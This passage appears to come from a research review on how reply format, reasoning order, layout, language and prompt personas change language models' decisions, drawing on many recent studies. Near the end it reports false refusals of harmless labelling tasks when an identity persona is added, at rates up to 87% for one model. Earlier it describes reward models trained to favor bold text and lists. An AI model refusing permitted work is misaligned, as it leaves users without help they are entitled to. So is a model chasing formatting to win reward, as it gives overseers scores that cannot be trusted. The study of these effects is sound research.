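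Benchmarks of format-following can't supply the missing error rate either. *ReFormBench* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models could depart from the layout they had chosen unprompted, for example by dropping a bulleted list. A model succeeded only if it made the change in every version of the instruction that called for it, and overall scores ranged from 34% to 65%. But the models answered each question afresh instead of rewriting their earlier replies, so the benchmark measures whether they followed the formatting instruction, not whether reformatting an answer preserves its content. Gao and colleagues say that future tests should check the quality of the content.

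*The Brain That Goes Quiet* (2026) reports a tiny but more direct test, in which a small model had to repeat a fixed answer word for word. It succeeded all nine times when the answer came as a bare line after a marker, but failed all nine times when the same answer came in quotation marks or in a JSON field. In another trial it changed "VRAM slack" (graphics card memory) to "RAM slack" (the computer's main memory). A larger model would probably copy a short answer more reliably, but the test shows that a model can rewrite an answer even when asked only to repeat it.

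Errors of this kind are hard to catch with simple checks. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) studied repeated edits to documents and found that deletion accounted for 70% to 73% of the damage done by weaker models, but only 22% to 27% for two Claude 4.6 models. The stronger models mostly altered text, so a check for deleted passages would miss most of their errors. *Right Values, Wrong Places* (2026) describes JSON that contains every correct value but attaches some of them to the wrong record, so a developer has to check each value together with its place. The paper suggests having the model state the full path of each record and letting a program assemble the structure, which moves more of the formatting into code.

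### Where the rendered text goes next

If code formats the output after a decision is made, the format can't affect that decision. But even if the code renders the decision perfectly, the formatted text can affect other decisions if it later reaches a model, a judge or a training set.

Formatting added after a decision can still affect later decisions, most directly when the formatted text goes back into a model's context. Chat software normally sends earlier replies back to the model with each new message, and agents read files that they or other agents have written. In *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial document services the same records as plain text, Markdown, JSON or CSV (a plain-text table). In one case, a service running GPT-4o had to decide which of two patients needed care more urgently. It noted a leg fracture and correctly gave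 the patients equal priority when the records were in a text file, but when the same facts were in a CSV file, it put one patient first and cited the patients' jobs.

Across 1,000 records and all four services, the decision differed between at least two formats 41% of the time. Some of that was noise, because repeated runs on the same file often disagreed too. But noise is unlikely to explain the drop in accuracy on one set of health records, from an average of 93% with plain text to 68% with CSV. Markdown had a much smaller effect. On medical exam questions, it changed 2% to 7% of answers compared with plain text, depending on the service, while CSV changed 14% to 74%. The services extract text from files in different ways before passing it to the model, so these figures apply to whole products and not just their models.

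A developer can avoid this problem by formatting only the copy people see and returning the model's original text to the context. That doesn't help if the next reader is a judge model. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judge models 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose, and tried each pair in both orders. The score below is the share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for prose, so a judge that favored neither format would score zero.

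| Judge | Preference for Markdown |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 |

Formatting might make an answer easier to read, so Soumik also compared the judges with people on 30 of the pairs. The people chose Markdown 57% of the time, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. There were only two human raters, one of them Soumik, and they agreed on barely half the pairs. A language model wrote the pairs, so their content may not match as exactly as it would if code had done the formatting. Even so, the gap between the people and the two Gemini judges is large enough that the 30 pairs leave little doubt about it.

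Larger samples suggest that people like formatting too, though less strongly. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzed 137,113 votes in a French arena, a website where people compare replies from two models. A reply with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, which would raise an even chance to 54%. This is a correlation, and replies with more bold text may also have been better in ways the analysis didn't measure. Adjusting for formatting hardly changed the overall ranking of models.

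Developers can use votes like these to train a reward model, which predicts the reply people would prefer and then scores a chatbot's replies during training. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of human choices, the preferred replies to general questions had about three times as many headings as the rejected ones. Even a small share of biased examples can make a reward model favor formatting. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports an experiment that added false preferences to clean training data, with 0.7% of the pairs favoring bold text over the same text without it and 1.4% favoring lists. The resulting reward model favored bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%.

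These results show that formatting can distort the scores used in training, but they don't measure the effect on a chatbot's later decisions. A chatbot trained on such scores might learn only to use more bold type. It could also learn to give worse answers if the reward model ranked a well-formatted mistake above a plain correct reply. In the same experiment, filtering out the biased examples only partly reduced the preference for formatting and made the reward model substantially worse at recognizing good replies.

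## Does the format change which answer is chosen when none is wrong?

A format request can change which acceptable answer a model gives, and an accuracy test can't detect the change. For example, a travel app might suggest Paris instead of Lisbon after its developer switches to JSON, but its score would stay the same because both answers are acceptable. An experiment designed to detect such changes included the fruit question, on which GPT-5.6 Terra switched from mango to apple.

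### Naming a tree in JSON

In July 2026 Parikh compared the answers of 44 models to 31 short prompts. Thirty were requests like "Name a tree" or "Name a cheese", and the other was "Pick a word". In plain chat, each prompt ended with "Reply with one word only". The JSON version replaced that sentence with a clause asking for JSON with a single field called "word". Each model answered every prompt four times in each version, without a system prompt or constrained decoding.

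Parikh scored how unusual the answers were by their surprisal, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of an answer's probability. The probability comes from the other models' answers to the same prompt in the same format. Adding one to each count keeps an answer that no other model gave from having a probability of zero:

surprisal = −log₂ ((times other models gave this answer + 1) / (other models' answers + number of different answers))

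Suppose the other models name a tree 60 times, with 47 oaks, 7 maples and 6 pines, and the model being scored answers oak three times and yew once. Adding one to the count for each of the four trees brings the total to 64. Oak then has a surprisal of −log₂(48/64), or about 0.42 bits, and yew has −log₂(1/64), or 6 bits. The model's average is (3 × 0.42 + 6) / 4, or about 1.8 bits. Each additional bit means an answer is half as likely among the other models.

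The models' answers were more alike in JSON than in chat, with average surprisal falling from 1.80 bits to 1.58. That drop makes a typical answer only about 16% more likely, but some models and prompts changed much more. DeepSeek v3.2's surprisal fell from 2.63 bits to 1.32. On "Pick a word", "serendipity" rose from 41% of answers to 64%, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36.

The most common answer stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories. It changed in three categories where no answer had been dominant in chat: insects (from ant to butterfly), board games (chess to Monopoly) and dances (salsa to tango). The insect change may not be due to JSON. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), a larger study of chat answers, asked 41 of the models again in September and October, and the most common insect changed from ant to butterfly even though the format was the same.

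A second test in the July study rules out this kind of drift. Parikh found 144 answers that a model gave repeatedly although most other models gave something else, such as Claude Fable 5's gouda for cheese. Parikh then sampled each one 20 more times in both formats during a single run. Requesting JSON significantly shifted 76 of them (53%), far more than the roughly 10% Parikh would expect from false positives. In 29% of cases, the model switched to the answer most models give.

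The JSON format could also lead a model to give an unusual answer. When naming a color, Claude Fable 5 chose cerulean in 0% of chat replies and 100% of JSON replies. When naming an occupation, it chose carpenter in 0% of chat replies and 90% of JSON replies.

Only six of the 44 models had a statistically significant change in their own average surprisal, and all six became more conventional. They were DeepSeek v3.2, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 wasn't among them, even though its choice of color changed completely, so a model's decisions can change without a significant change in average surprisal, just as they can without a change in accuracy. Average surprisal can also change when a model mostly keeps its answers. Llama 4 Maverick had the largest rise, 0.56 bits, but its most common answer stayed the same in 24 of 31 categories. Its score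 rose mainly because the other models' answers had converged on different words.

### What other formats suggest about the cause

Parikh repeated the experiment with XML, YAML, CSV and plain square brackets. The brackets were a control to check whether any wrapper around the answer would have the same effect. The changes in surprisal below are for the models that followed each format at least 90% of the time.

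| Format requested | Change in average surprisal | "Serendipity" as a share of "Pick a word" answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (plain chat) | | 41% |
| JSON | −0.22 bits | 64% |
| XML | −0.23 bits | 59% |
| YAML | −0.09 bits (not significant) | 65% |
| CSV | −0.09 bits (not significant) | 52% |
| Square brackets | +0.13 bits | 41% |

Square brackets made the answers slightly more varied, so a wrapper alone doesn't make models more conventional. The last column shows that all four data formats made "serendipity" more common, including the two that had no reliable effect overall. This complicates Parikh's preferred explanation, which is that models are trained to use software tools. Parikh concludes that associations from pretraining probably contribute too.

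*The One-Word Census* gives some support to the tool-training explanation. It sampled an open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, before and after fine-tuning. The pretrained model never answered "serendipity" in 199 attempts, but after the first stage of fine-tuning that was its most common answer, at 14%. In the tool-use examples from that stage, an imitation random-word tool also returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. Parikh treats this link as only a correlation, and none of these answers were requested in JSON.

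The experiment used one wording per format, so it can't fully separate the effect of JSON from the effect of the particular sentence requesting it. Wording can matter a great deal. Models answered diamond 30% of the time when asked for "a gemstone" and 88% of the time when asked for "a precious stone". But the field name "word" can't explain the results, because the YAML and CSV requests used it too.

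Lower temperature and constrained decoding are also poor explanations. If providers had lowered the temperature for requests that mentioned JSON, each model would have repeated itself much more, but the number of different answers per model barely fell. Constrained decoding added little. On the 36 models whose providers could enforce a schema, average surprisal was 1.79 bits in chat, 1.56 when the prompt requested JSON, and 1.53 when the decoder also enforced it. Lee and colleagues similarly found that most of the loss in accuracy came from requesting the format.

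A developer who wants the answer a model would give in chat can therefore ask for one word and have ordinary code put it into JSON. But the one-word limit is itself a format, and Parikh tested its effect by removing it. Oak made up 94% of tree answers with the limit and 95% without it. When models named a painter, however, the most common answer was Picasso with the limit and Vincent van Gogh without it.

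### From trees to schedules and approvals

Some practical tasks have several correct answers, and the choice among them can matter to the people affected. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, gave models logic puzzles about placing five items in five places, with two, four or six valid arrangements. When there were six, each model's most common valid arrangement made up 58% to 72% of its valid replies, compared with about 26% if it had chosen at random.

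Hou and Tang then reversed the order in which the prompt listed the places. The three models they tested this way became 42 to 49 percentage points more likely to give the solution that an orderly search would now reach first. The models could also find the other solutions, which they gave 95% to 100% of the time when extra clues ruled out the rest. If the items were nurses and the places were shifts, the order of a list would affect who worked nights, even though every roster would pass an accuracy test. But this experiment changed the layout of the question, so we can't infer from it how large the effect of a reply format would be.

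*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) offers more reassuring evidence. It reports how much an emotional story changed eight models' decisions to approve or deny a request in nine scenarios. The change was −0.5 percentage points when the models replied in JSON and −0.8 when they explained themselves in free text, each with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The reply format therefore made little difference to the story's influence. However, this comparison would miss a format effect that raised approvals equally with and without the story. The decisions were also governed by rules, which leave a model less freedom than "Name a tree" does.

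### Choosing an option and writing an opinion

Researchers have studied format effects most closely on questions about values, where people disagree about the right answer. Early studies often gave models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with 62 propositions, four levels of agreement and no neutral option. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that 10 of 12 such studies used prompts meant to make the model pick an option.

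Without that pressure, four of the ten models tested never picked an option, and the most compliant model picked one only 76% of the time. Of 100 sampled replies that didn't pick an option, 95 emphasized that the model couldn't express an opinion, and 63 gave arguments for both sides.

Röttger and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to take a clear stance in free text. They used ten wordings for each format and compared the majority answers. GPT-3.5 went from agreeing to disagreeing on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral 7B on 23. Neither model went from disagreeing to agreeing on any. Random variation would have produced changes in both directions, so this is good evidence of a systematic effect. The free-text prompts also described a new situation, such as writing a blog or speaking on a podcast, which may account for part of the effect.

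*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) tested three small open models on 360 questions that test for gender stereotypes. The content of the questions stayed the same, but the models either chose from a list, rated their agreement with statements, or answered freely. In one passage, a girl finds her mathematics class too easy and a boy is afraid of failing, and the question is who is bad at mathematics. Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three models when it chose from a list and the least biased when it answered freely.

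Bias scores were lower in free text partly because the models more often avoided naming anyone. The model that labeled the replies counted refusals, hedges and off-topic answers all as "unknown", so the lower scores don't show that the underlying bias was smaller. Rating scales also hid bias, because strong ratings for and against the stereotype canceled out in the average.

These questions have correct answers, although the correct answer is "unknown" when the passage doesn't settle the question. Merzlyakova and colleagues therefore also used 158 opinion questions from American surveys. Mistral 7B came closest to the public's answers when it chose from a list but was furthest away when it rated statements, and the reverse was true of Gemma 3 12B. Part of this reversal comes from how the team averaged ratings. Rating is also a slightly different task, since a model can agree with two statements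 but choose only one from a list.

Answers to a questionnaire may not predict concrete decisions either. Barmettler (2026) reports in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* that models leaned left on a Swiss political questionnaire, but that nine leading models were more centrist when asked to vote on 48 real referenda. Two of them voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals, whether progressive or conservative. The referenda differed from the questionnaire in content as well as format, so these results don't isolate an effect of presentation.

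### Formats that leave no way to decline

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) points out that a questionnaire can't detect refusal. A model that would tell a real user it has no opinions still has to pick an option, and researchers record the pick as a preference.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness or privacy, should take priority, and also let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". The models gave one of these neutral answers in 48% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model. A format that offered only the two values would have recorded a preference in those comparisons too.

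Forced choices still contain some information. Mahajan and colleagues ranked each model's values and compared the ranking with the model's forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when the ranking came from forced choices between abstract values, and about 0.7 when the model could answer neutrally and the team excluded neutral answers from the ranking. The two-option format had apparently mixed firm preferences with nearly arbitrary ones.

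Developers face the same problem when they write a schema. The software needs a value in each field, but there may be good reason for the model not to supply one. OpenAI's developer documentation describes a partial solution, in which safety refusals arrive in a separate field outside the developer's schema. The program can then show the refusal to the user instead of treating it as data. This also makes false refusals easier to find. In the invented example where enforcing JSON cut refusals from 20% to about 3%, the model had no separate way to refuse.

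OpenAI's feature requires the model to fill every field in the schema, and the refusal field doesn't cover ordinary uncertainty. In one of the documentation's examples, a weather tool has a temperature unit field that accepts only F or C, so the model has to choose one even if the user hasn't named a unit. A second version also accepts "null", an empty value, which lets the model leave the unit unspecified. The documentation warns that a model will always try to follow the schema and may make up values when the input is unrelated to it. It suggests telling the model to return empty values or a fixed sentence in such cases.

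For the question about the raccoon and the tennis racket, a third value meaning "it depends" would let a program preserve the qualified answer the model gave in prose. But adding an option can also change which answer the model chooses. When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers in the concrete dilemmas, versions of one small Mistral model chose them nearly every time. A developer who adds "unsure" to a schema should therefore check how often the model uses it on questions it could answer.

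### Preference reversal in people

People's preferences can also depend on how they report them. Suppose one bet offers a 90% chance of winning $10 and another a 10% chance of winning $90. Both are worth $9 on average. Someone may choose the first bet when offered the pair, yet set a higher price on the second when asked what each is worth. Psychologists call this a preference reversal.

In *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) traced preference reversal mainly to a failure of procedure invariance, the principle that equivalent ways of asking for a preference should produce the same ranking. They found that people especially overprice bets with a small chance of a large payoff. They argued that because prices and payoffs are both amounts of money, people give the payoff more weight when setting a price than when choosing between bets.

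Behavioral neutrality is a similar requirement for models, and the experiments on people show that it is hard to meet. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, 2026) reports an effect in models like the one Tversky and colleagues describe. Changing how a model expresses a preference can determine whether a particular feature of the options affects its choice.

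Some reversals in models have a simpler explanation. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) reports that a model called Clef chose the same text in 68% of pairs when asked which was more helpful and when asked which was less helpful. No consistent ranking could produce both answers, but the model may have failed to adjust when the question asked for the less helpful text. Merzlyakova and colleagues likewise caution that similar patterns of answers in people and models aren't evidence of a shared process.

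## Does the order or layout of written reasoning change the decision?

If a model works out its answer by writing the reasoning, moving that reasoning from before the answer to after it should change the answer, even though the reader gets the same two parts either way. The order shouldn't matter if the answer is already determined and the reasoning only justifies it, and neither should bullet points or line breaks.

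Since most language models write from left to right, an explanation that follows the answer cannot affect it. Asking for the answer first keeps the explanation for the reader but removes it from the computation that produces the answer. When the reasoning comes first, the probability of a decision is an average over every piece of reasoning *r* that the model might write:

P(d | x, reasoning first) = Σᵣ P(r | x) × P(d | x, r)

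When the answer comes first, the model has to decide before writing any reasoning. The order is neutral if the model is as likely to reach each decision this way as when it reasons first. This is true if the model would reach the same decision whatever reasoning it wrote, but it can also be true by coincidence. Suppose a model approves 60% of loans when it answers immediately. If, when it reasons first, half of its lines of reasoning lead it to approve 90% of the time and the other half 30%, it still approves 60% overall, even though the reasoning changes the chance of approval in every reply.

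### How early the answer settles

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that much written reasoning comes after the decision. They had each model write out its full reasoning, then cut the text off after each sentence. At each cut, they added the marker that ends the reasoning and the opening words of an answer, and recorded what the model answered. Each question therefore had a series of answers, from one with no reasoning to one with all of it. They tested four Qwen3 models, and GPT-OSS-20B at two levels of reasoning effort.

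| Task | Questions on which the answer never changed |
| --- | --- |
| Choosing a software tool | 87–99% |
| Writing a search query | 54–88% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 50–68% |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 8–31% |

The paper's headline figure is that the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, changed its answer on only 32% of queries, but this average combines tasks with very different results. The models nearly always kept the choice they would have made without reasoning when choosing a tool, but usually changed their answer in mathematics. Some of the changes were noise, because the team sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.6. But ignoring changes that didn't last for several sentences raised the share of unchanged mathematics answers only to 13–38%.

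Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 760 more tokens after its answer had changed for the last time. On three harder tests, 32% to 67% of the reasoning came after the last change. This is good evidence that developers could often stop the reasoning early, but it doesn't mean the reasoning could come after the answer. If the answer stops changing halfway through, the first half of the reasoning may have produced it, and an answer-first layout would make the model answer without that half.

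In *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026), whose experiments were mainly on school mathematics, models committed to their final answers early less than 5% of the time. This seems to contradict the claim that models decide early. The methods differ, but much of the disagreement disappears when we compare similar tasks, because Datta and colleagues' models also seldom settled on a numeric answer before reasoning.

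### Models that can fill in the answer last

The most direct test of order is to give a model the same problems and change only which part of the response the prompt asks for first. Yu, Fu and colleagues did this in *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) with an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B, and with diffusion models, which don't have to write from left to right.

A masked diffusion model starts with a reply made entirely of blanks. At each step it predicts all the blanks at once, keeps the highest-confidence predictions and leaves the rest blank. It can therefore fill in the answer after the reasoning, even if the answer appears first in the reply. This lets researchers put the answer first without forcing the model to compute it first, which they can't do with an ordinary model that writes from left to right.

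The team wrote 1,000 problems in which the model had to find several numbers hidden in a long passage and put them into a formula. They also used a setting that forced one diffusion model, LLaDA-8B, to fill in the blanks from left to right.

| Model | Reasoning first | Answer first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.8% | 29.4% |
| LLaDA-8B, most confident blanks first | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| LLaDA-8B, left to right | 64.0% | 47.2% |

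Qwen lost 62 points when only the order requested in the prompt changed, which is strong evidence that order can change decisions. The same problem probably affected the GPT-3.5 Turbo JSON replies described earlier, in which the answer field came first. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the model reason before it formats its reply.

LLaDA lost only 12 points with its usual setting. When the answer came first on the page, the model filled it in after about 10 steps for simple additions, but after about 63 steps when the formula also included a multiplication, by which time it had filled in much of the reasoning. This advantage weakened when the answer looked about as easy as the reasoning, because the model then often filled in the answer too soon.

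In the last row of the table, forcing LLaDA to write from left to right raised its accuracy loss to 17 points, still far below Qwen's 62, so the order of computation explains only part of the difference between the two models. LLaDA also had less accuracy to lose and was trained differently. Dream-7B, a diffusion model built from an ordinary model's weights, generally lost more than LLaDA and less than Qwen, so some sensitivity to order may come from training on left-to-right text.

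### When answering first works better

Models can do better when they give the answer before the reasoning. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave two models questions about videos, with prompts that differed only in whether the reasoning or the answer came first. Both models scored 1.1 to 4.1 points higher on all three tests when they answered first. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, rose from 50.9% to 54.5% on one of them.

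The paper is mainly about embodied decisions, such as which way a car should turn. Its main comparison is between models trained to reason first and models trained to decide first, so it doesn't isolate the effect of order. But the team also trained one model on an equal mixture of both layouts and then prompted it each way, which changed the prescribed order while keeping the weights the same. That model scored 71.7 out of 100 on navigation commands when it reasoned first and 74.0 when it decided first.

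Lin and colleagues suggest that, in a capable model, a written description can interfere with the step from image to action. A version with little driving knowledge scored 68.9 when trained with reasoning and 63.7 without it, while the most capable version scored 72.1 with reasoning and 73.5 without. This partly fits the conditional view that order matters only if a model needs the written reasoning. But on that view, the capable model should have scored the same both ways, and it scored slightly lower with reasoning.

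The team then tested whether the reasoning controlled the decision. They replaced the capable model's reasoning with a fixed passage that recommended turning right, whatever the camera showed, and the score fell from 72.1 to 11.8. When they swapped left and right in the model's own reasoning, the score fell to 16.8. But in both cases the altered text stated the wrong decision outright, so the model could have copied that conclusion without using the reasoning that led to it.

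An experiment by Garcia distinguishes between the two possibilities. Models read a correct worked solution to a mathematics problem that ended with a wrong answer line, then gave their own answers. Models with about 7 billion parameters almost never gave the right answer. The 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 copied the wrong answer 30% of the time, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did so only about 1% of the time. The driving model was built on a 7-billion-parameter language model, so copying is a plausible explanation for its collapse.

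The position of an answer line, a layout choice, can also mislead researchers about which reasoning matters. When Garcia introduced errors into the last third of worked solutions, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy fell by 76 points. After Garcia removed only the line stating the answer, the same kind of error lowered accuracy by 4 points, because the model had mostly been relying on that line. A developer who passes finished reasoning to a small model for reformatting should therefore check the last stated answer especially carefully.

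### Explaining a choice that has no right answer

Order can also affect the opinions a model gives. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, had three models answer a survey about affordable housing on behalf of described respondents. Each model answered matched prompts with a choice alone, with a choice followed by a brief explanation, and with an explanation followed by a choice. The table compares the last two layouts with the choice alone, using 360 answers for each model and layout.

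| Model | Same choice when choosing first | Same choice when explaining first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4% | 79.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 79.4% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 64.7% |

The middle column is a baseline. An explanation written after the choice can't influence it, so disagreements in that column must come from random sampling or from the prompt's mention of an explanation. Explaining first cut agreement by a further 34 points for Gemma and 17 for Qwen, far more than sampling noise could explain. For Phi-4 the further drop was only 9 points, because its choices were already unstable.

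Gemma's support for the housing fell by 0.36 points on a four-point scale when it explained before choosing, and Qwen's fell by 0.16. Phi-4's average hardly changed, but 15.3% of its choices became less supportive and 14.4% became more supportive.

All three models also mentioned the distance to the proposed housing more often when the explanation came first. Writing about distance may have made the models weigh it more heavily, but we can't conclude this from the experiment, because nobody controlled what the models wrote in their explanations. We also can't tell from the experiment which order gives the better answer.

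### Adding a reasoning field

Some experiments that seem to be about order compare reasoning with no reasoning. In *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, Lin (2026) asked models to sort 48 short workplace messages into four categories by how each message arranged its conclusion and reason. The categories had made-up names such as "tomil", so the models had to use the definitions, which Lin put in the descriptions of the JSON fields. One schema had only a label field, and the other also required a reasoning field before the label.

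The reasoning field raised accuracy for every model setup Lin tested it on. GPT-4.1 rose from 77.1% to 97.9%, GPT-5.4 without private reasoning from 80.0% to 100%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 53.8% to 77.5%. Lin repeated each test five times on the same 48 messages, so the 21-point gain for GPT-4.1 amounts to about ten messages. The gains are large enough to take seriously, but their size could be quite different on another set of messages.

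Lin didn't test a schema with the reasoning field after the label. In an ordinary model, that schema should do about as well as one without the field, for the reason given at the start of this section, though the prompt would differ slightly. The experiment supports adding a reasoning field before the label, but it didn't measure the effect of swapping two existing fields.

The visible order may still matter for a model that reasons privately before it replies. With private reasoning set to medium effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 81.7% to 99.2% when Lin added the visible field. The model may have used little private reasoning on such short messages, or the field may have directed its attention to the definitions.

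### Bullet points, bad grammar and brevity

Once the reasoning comes before the answer, its appearance seems to matter much less. Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, tried 31 prompts on mathematics problems. Some limited the length, while others asked for bullet points, no spaces or line breaks, abbreviated words or bad grammar. These are accuracies for some of the prompts on one set of 500 problems:

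| Instruction | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give only the final answer | 42% | 48% | 43% |
| Think step by step | 81% | 81% | 74% |
| Use only bullet points | 75% | 76% | 70% |
| Use only numbers or equations | 79% | 77% | 63% |
| Don't use proper grammar | 79% | 77% | 68% |

The models scored 31 to 39 points lower without reasoning than with step-by-step reasoning. Changing the style of the reasoning usually lowered scores by 2 to 6 points. The exception was Llama, which lost 11 points when its reasoning was written in numbers and equations. With 500 problems, the smallest losses could be due to chance.

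Even the losses from bullet points may come from shorter reasoning rather than the format. GPT-4o used 586 tokens on average when thinking step by step but only 185 in bullet points. Lee, Che and Peng found that accuracy depended much more on length than on style. They propose that each problem has a minimum number of tokens that a model needs to solve it, whatever the style. This rule matched about 90% to 97% of the results, but that is weaker evidence than it seems, because they chose each minimum to fit the same results and a problem that a model always or never solves fits automatically.

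Length may matter only because short replies leave out steps. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tried to hold the steps fixed. They sampled many replies to each problem from 25 models, then paired a short reply with one at least 1.5 times as long that a judge model rated as following the same plan. Without this matching, length looked harmful because models write more when they are struggling.

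When the plan was held fixed, reply length made almost no difference to accuracy for most models trained to reason. Their longer replies were 0.5 points less accurate on average on competition mathematics problems. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.9 points from longer replies, and the older Mistral 7B gained 7.9 on school mathematics. Where extra text helped, it tended to contain checks of the working, while restating or elaborating made no difference, so two replies with the same plan can still differ in substance.

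Wang and Reid also had models write short and long versions of the same reasoning, then answer from each version with its numbers hidden. The long versions usually raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points, but many of these gains were too small to distinguish from chance. A request for brevity is probably close to neutral on average if the model cuts only padding. A developer can't be sure in advance that it will, because the same request may lead the model to skip a step or a check.

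*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) examines whether labels such as "Step 1:" affect how a model reasons, using simple classifiers that identify the current step of a solution from the model's internal activity. Classifiers trained on solutions with step labels also worked on solutions from a prompt that didn't ask for labels, with accuracies of 83% to 93% depending on the step. This suggests that the model goes through similar stages either way. However, the model used the labels without being asked in 64.5% of cases, so the two sets of solutions may not have looked very different. The experiment didn't test whether the labels changed any answers.

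The evidence on layout is also limited because nearly all of it comes from mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. The widest comparison of styles used models from 2024 and reports average accuracy but not which answers changed. None of these experiments changes the line breaks or bullets while keeping every word of the reasoning the same.

### The language of the reasoning

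A developer may also want a model to reason in the user's language, so that the user can read the reasoning. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, ran into this problem when it trained a model by reinforcement learning, which rewards replies that score well. The company rewarded correct answers without prescribing how the model should reason, and the model sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. For its successor, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains, the company added a reward for keeping to one language:

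language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

The reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people preferred the result.

*Think Natively* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for a smaller model trained to reason in several languages. Without the language reward, the model was more accurate but answered every question in English. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) describes how reasoning drifts back to the language that dominated pretraining as reinforcement learning continues. Models seem to reason better in that language, so a reward for accuracy alone pushes them toward it.

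These experiments compare models after different training, so a developer can't use them to predict what will happen when a prompt asks an existing model to switch languages. Lee, Che and Peng tested this by telling models to respond in Chinese to the same 500 mathematics problems. Compared with their scores when thinking step by step, GPT-4o lost 6 points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 5 and Llama 3.3 70B lost none. GPT-4o's Chinese replies were also little more than half as long as its step-by-step replies, at 326 tokens, so the language may not be the only cause of its loss.

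## Does a persona in the prompt change refusals and accuracy?

A persona in the prompt can change both refusals and accuracy. Naming an identity raised one model's false refusals from almost none to 13%, and expert roles have lowered accuracy by several points. But most of these personas change more than how the model sounds, which weakens the results as evidence about presentation alone.

### Voice, role and identity

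A voice is a manner of speaking, such as friendly or terse. A role is a job, such as doctor or safety monitor. An identity is a fact about who the speaker is, such as a religion or a disability. Only a voice is plausibly just presentation. A role often includes instructions about what to do, and an identity adds information that may bear on the answer. For example, a model playing an observant Muslim should answer a question about what to cook for dinner differently from one playing an atheist, and that difference is not a failure of neutrality.

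*Mind the Style* (2026) changed only a chatbot's voice. The chatbot guided people around a map, giving the same directions in either a friendly or a direct style, but the experiment measured how the style affected the users, not whether it changed the chatbot's decisions.

Products rarely keep voice separate from instructions about what the model does. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) reprints two persona prompts that a company wrote for a field experiment. One specifies a steady, concise voice but also prohibits "unnecessary emotional processing", which limits what the model may talk about. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has "output styles" that set role, tone and format together. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the Proactive style makes the agent start work at once and assume reasonable answers to routine decisions instead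 of asking.

### Fifteen identities and sixteen models

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues tested 15 identities, covering gender, race, religion and disability, on 16 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In a logic task, the models had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In two other tasks, they had to judge whether a text was polite and whether it was offensive. All three tasks are harmless, so every refusal was a false refusal.

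The team used nine wordings, with three phrasings at each of three levels of strictness. They left the form of the reply open at the loosest level, asked for only a label at the next, and at the strictest also insisted that the model pick one of the options. A program counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a listed phrase, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot".

| Model | Logic | Politeness | Offensiveness |
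| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-13B | 12.56% | 35.69% | 87.36% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.06% | 1.59% | 23.45% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 0% | 0.10% |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 0.15% | 11.86% | 17.27% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-7B | 0.08% | 0.03% | 0.19% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.05% | 7.71% | 13.18% |
| Mean of all 16 models | 1.37% | 5.64% | 14.68% |

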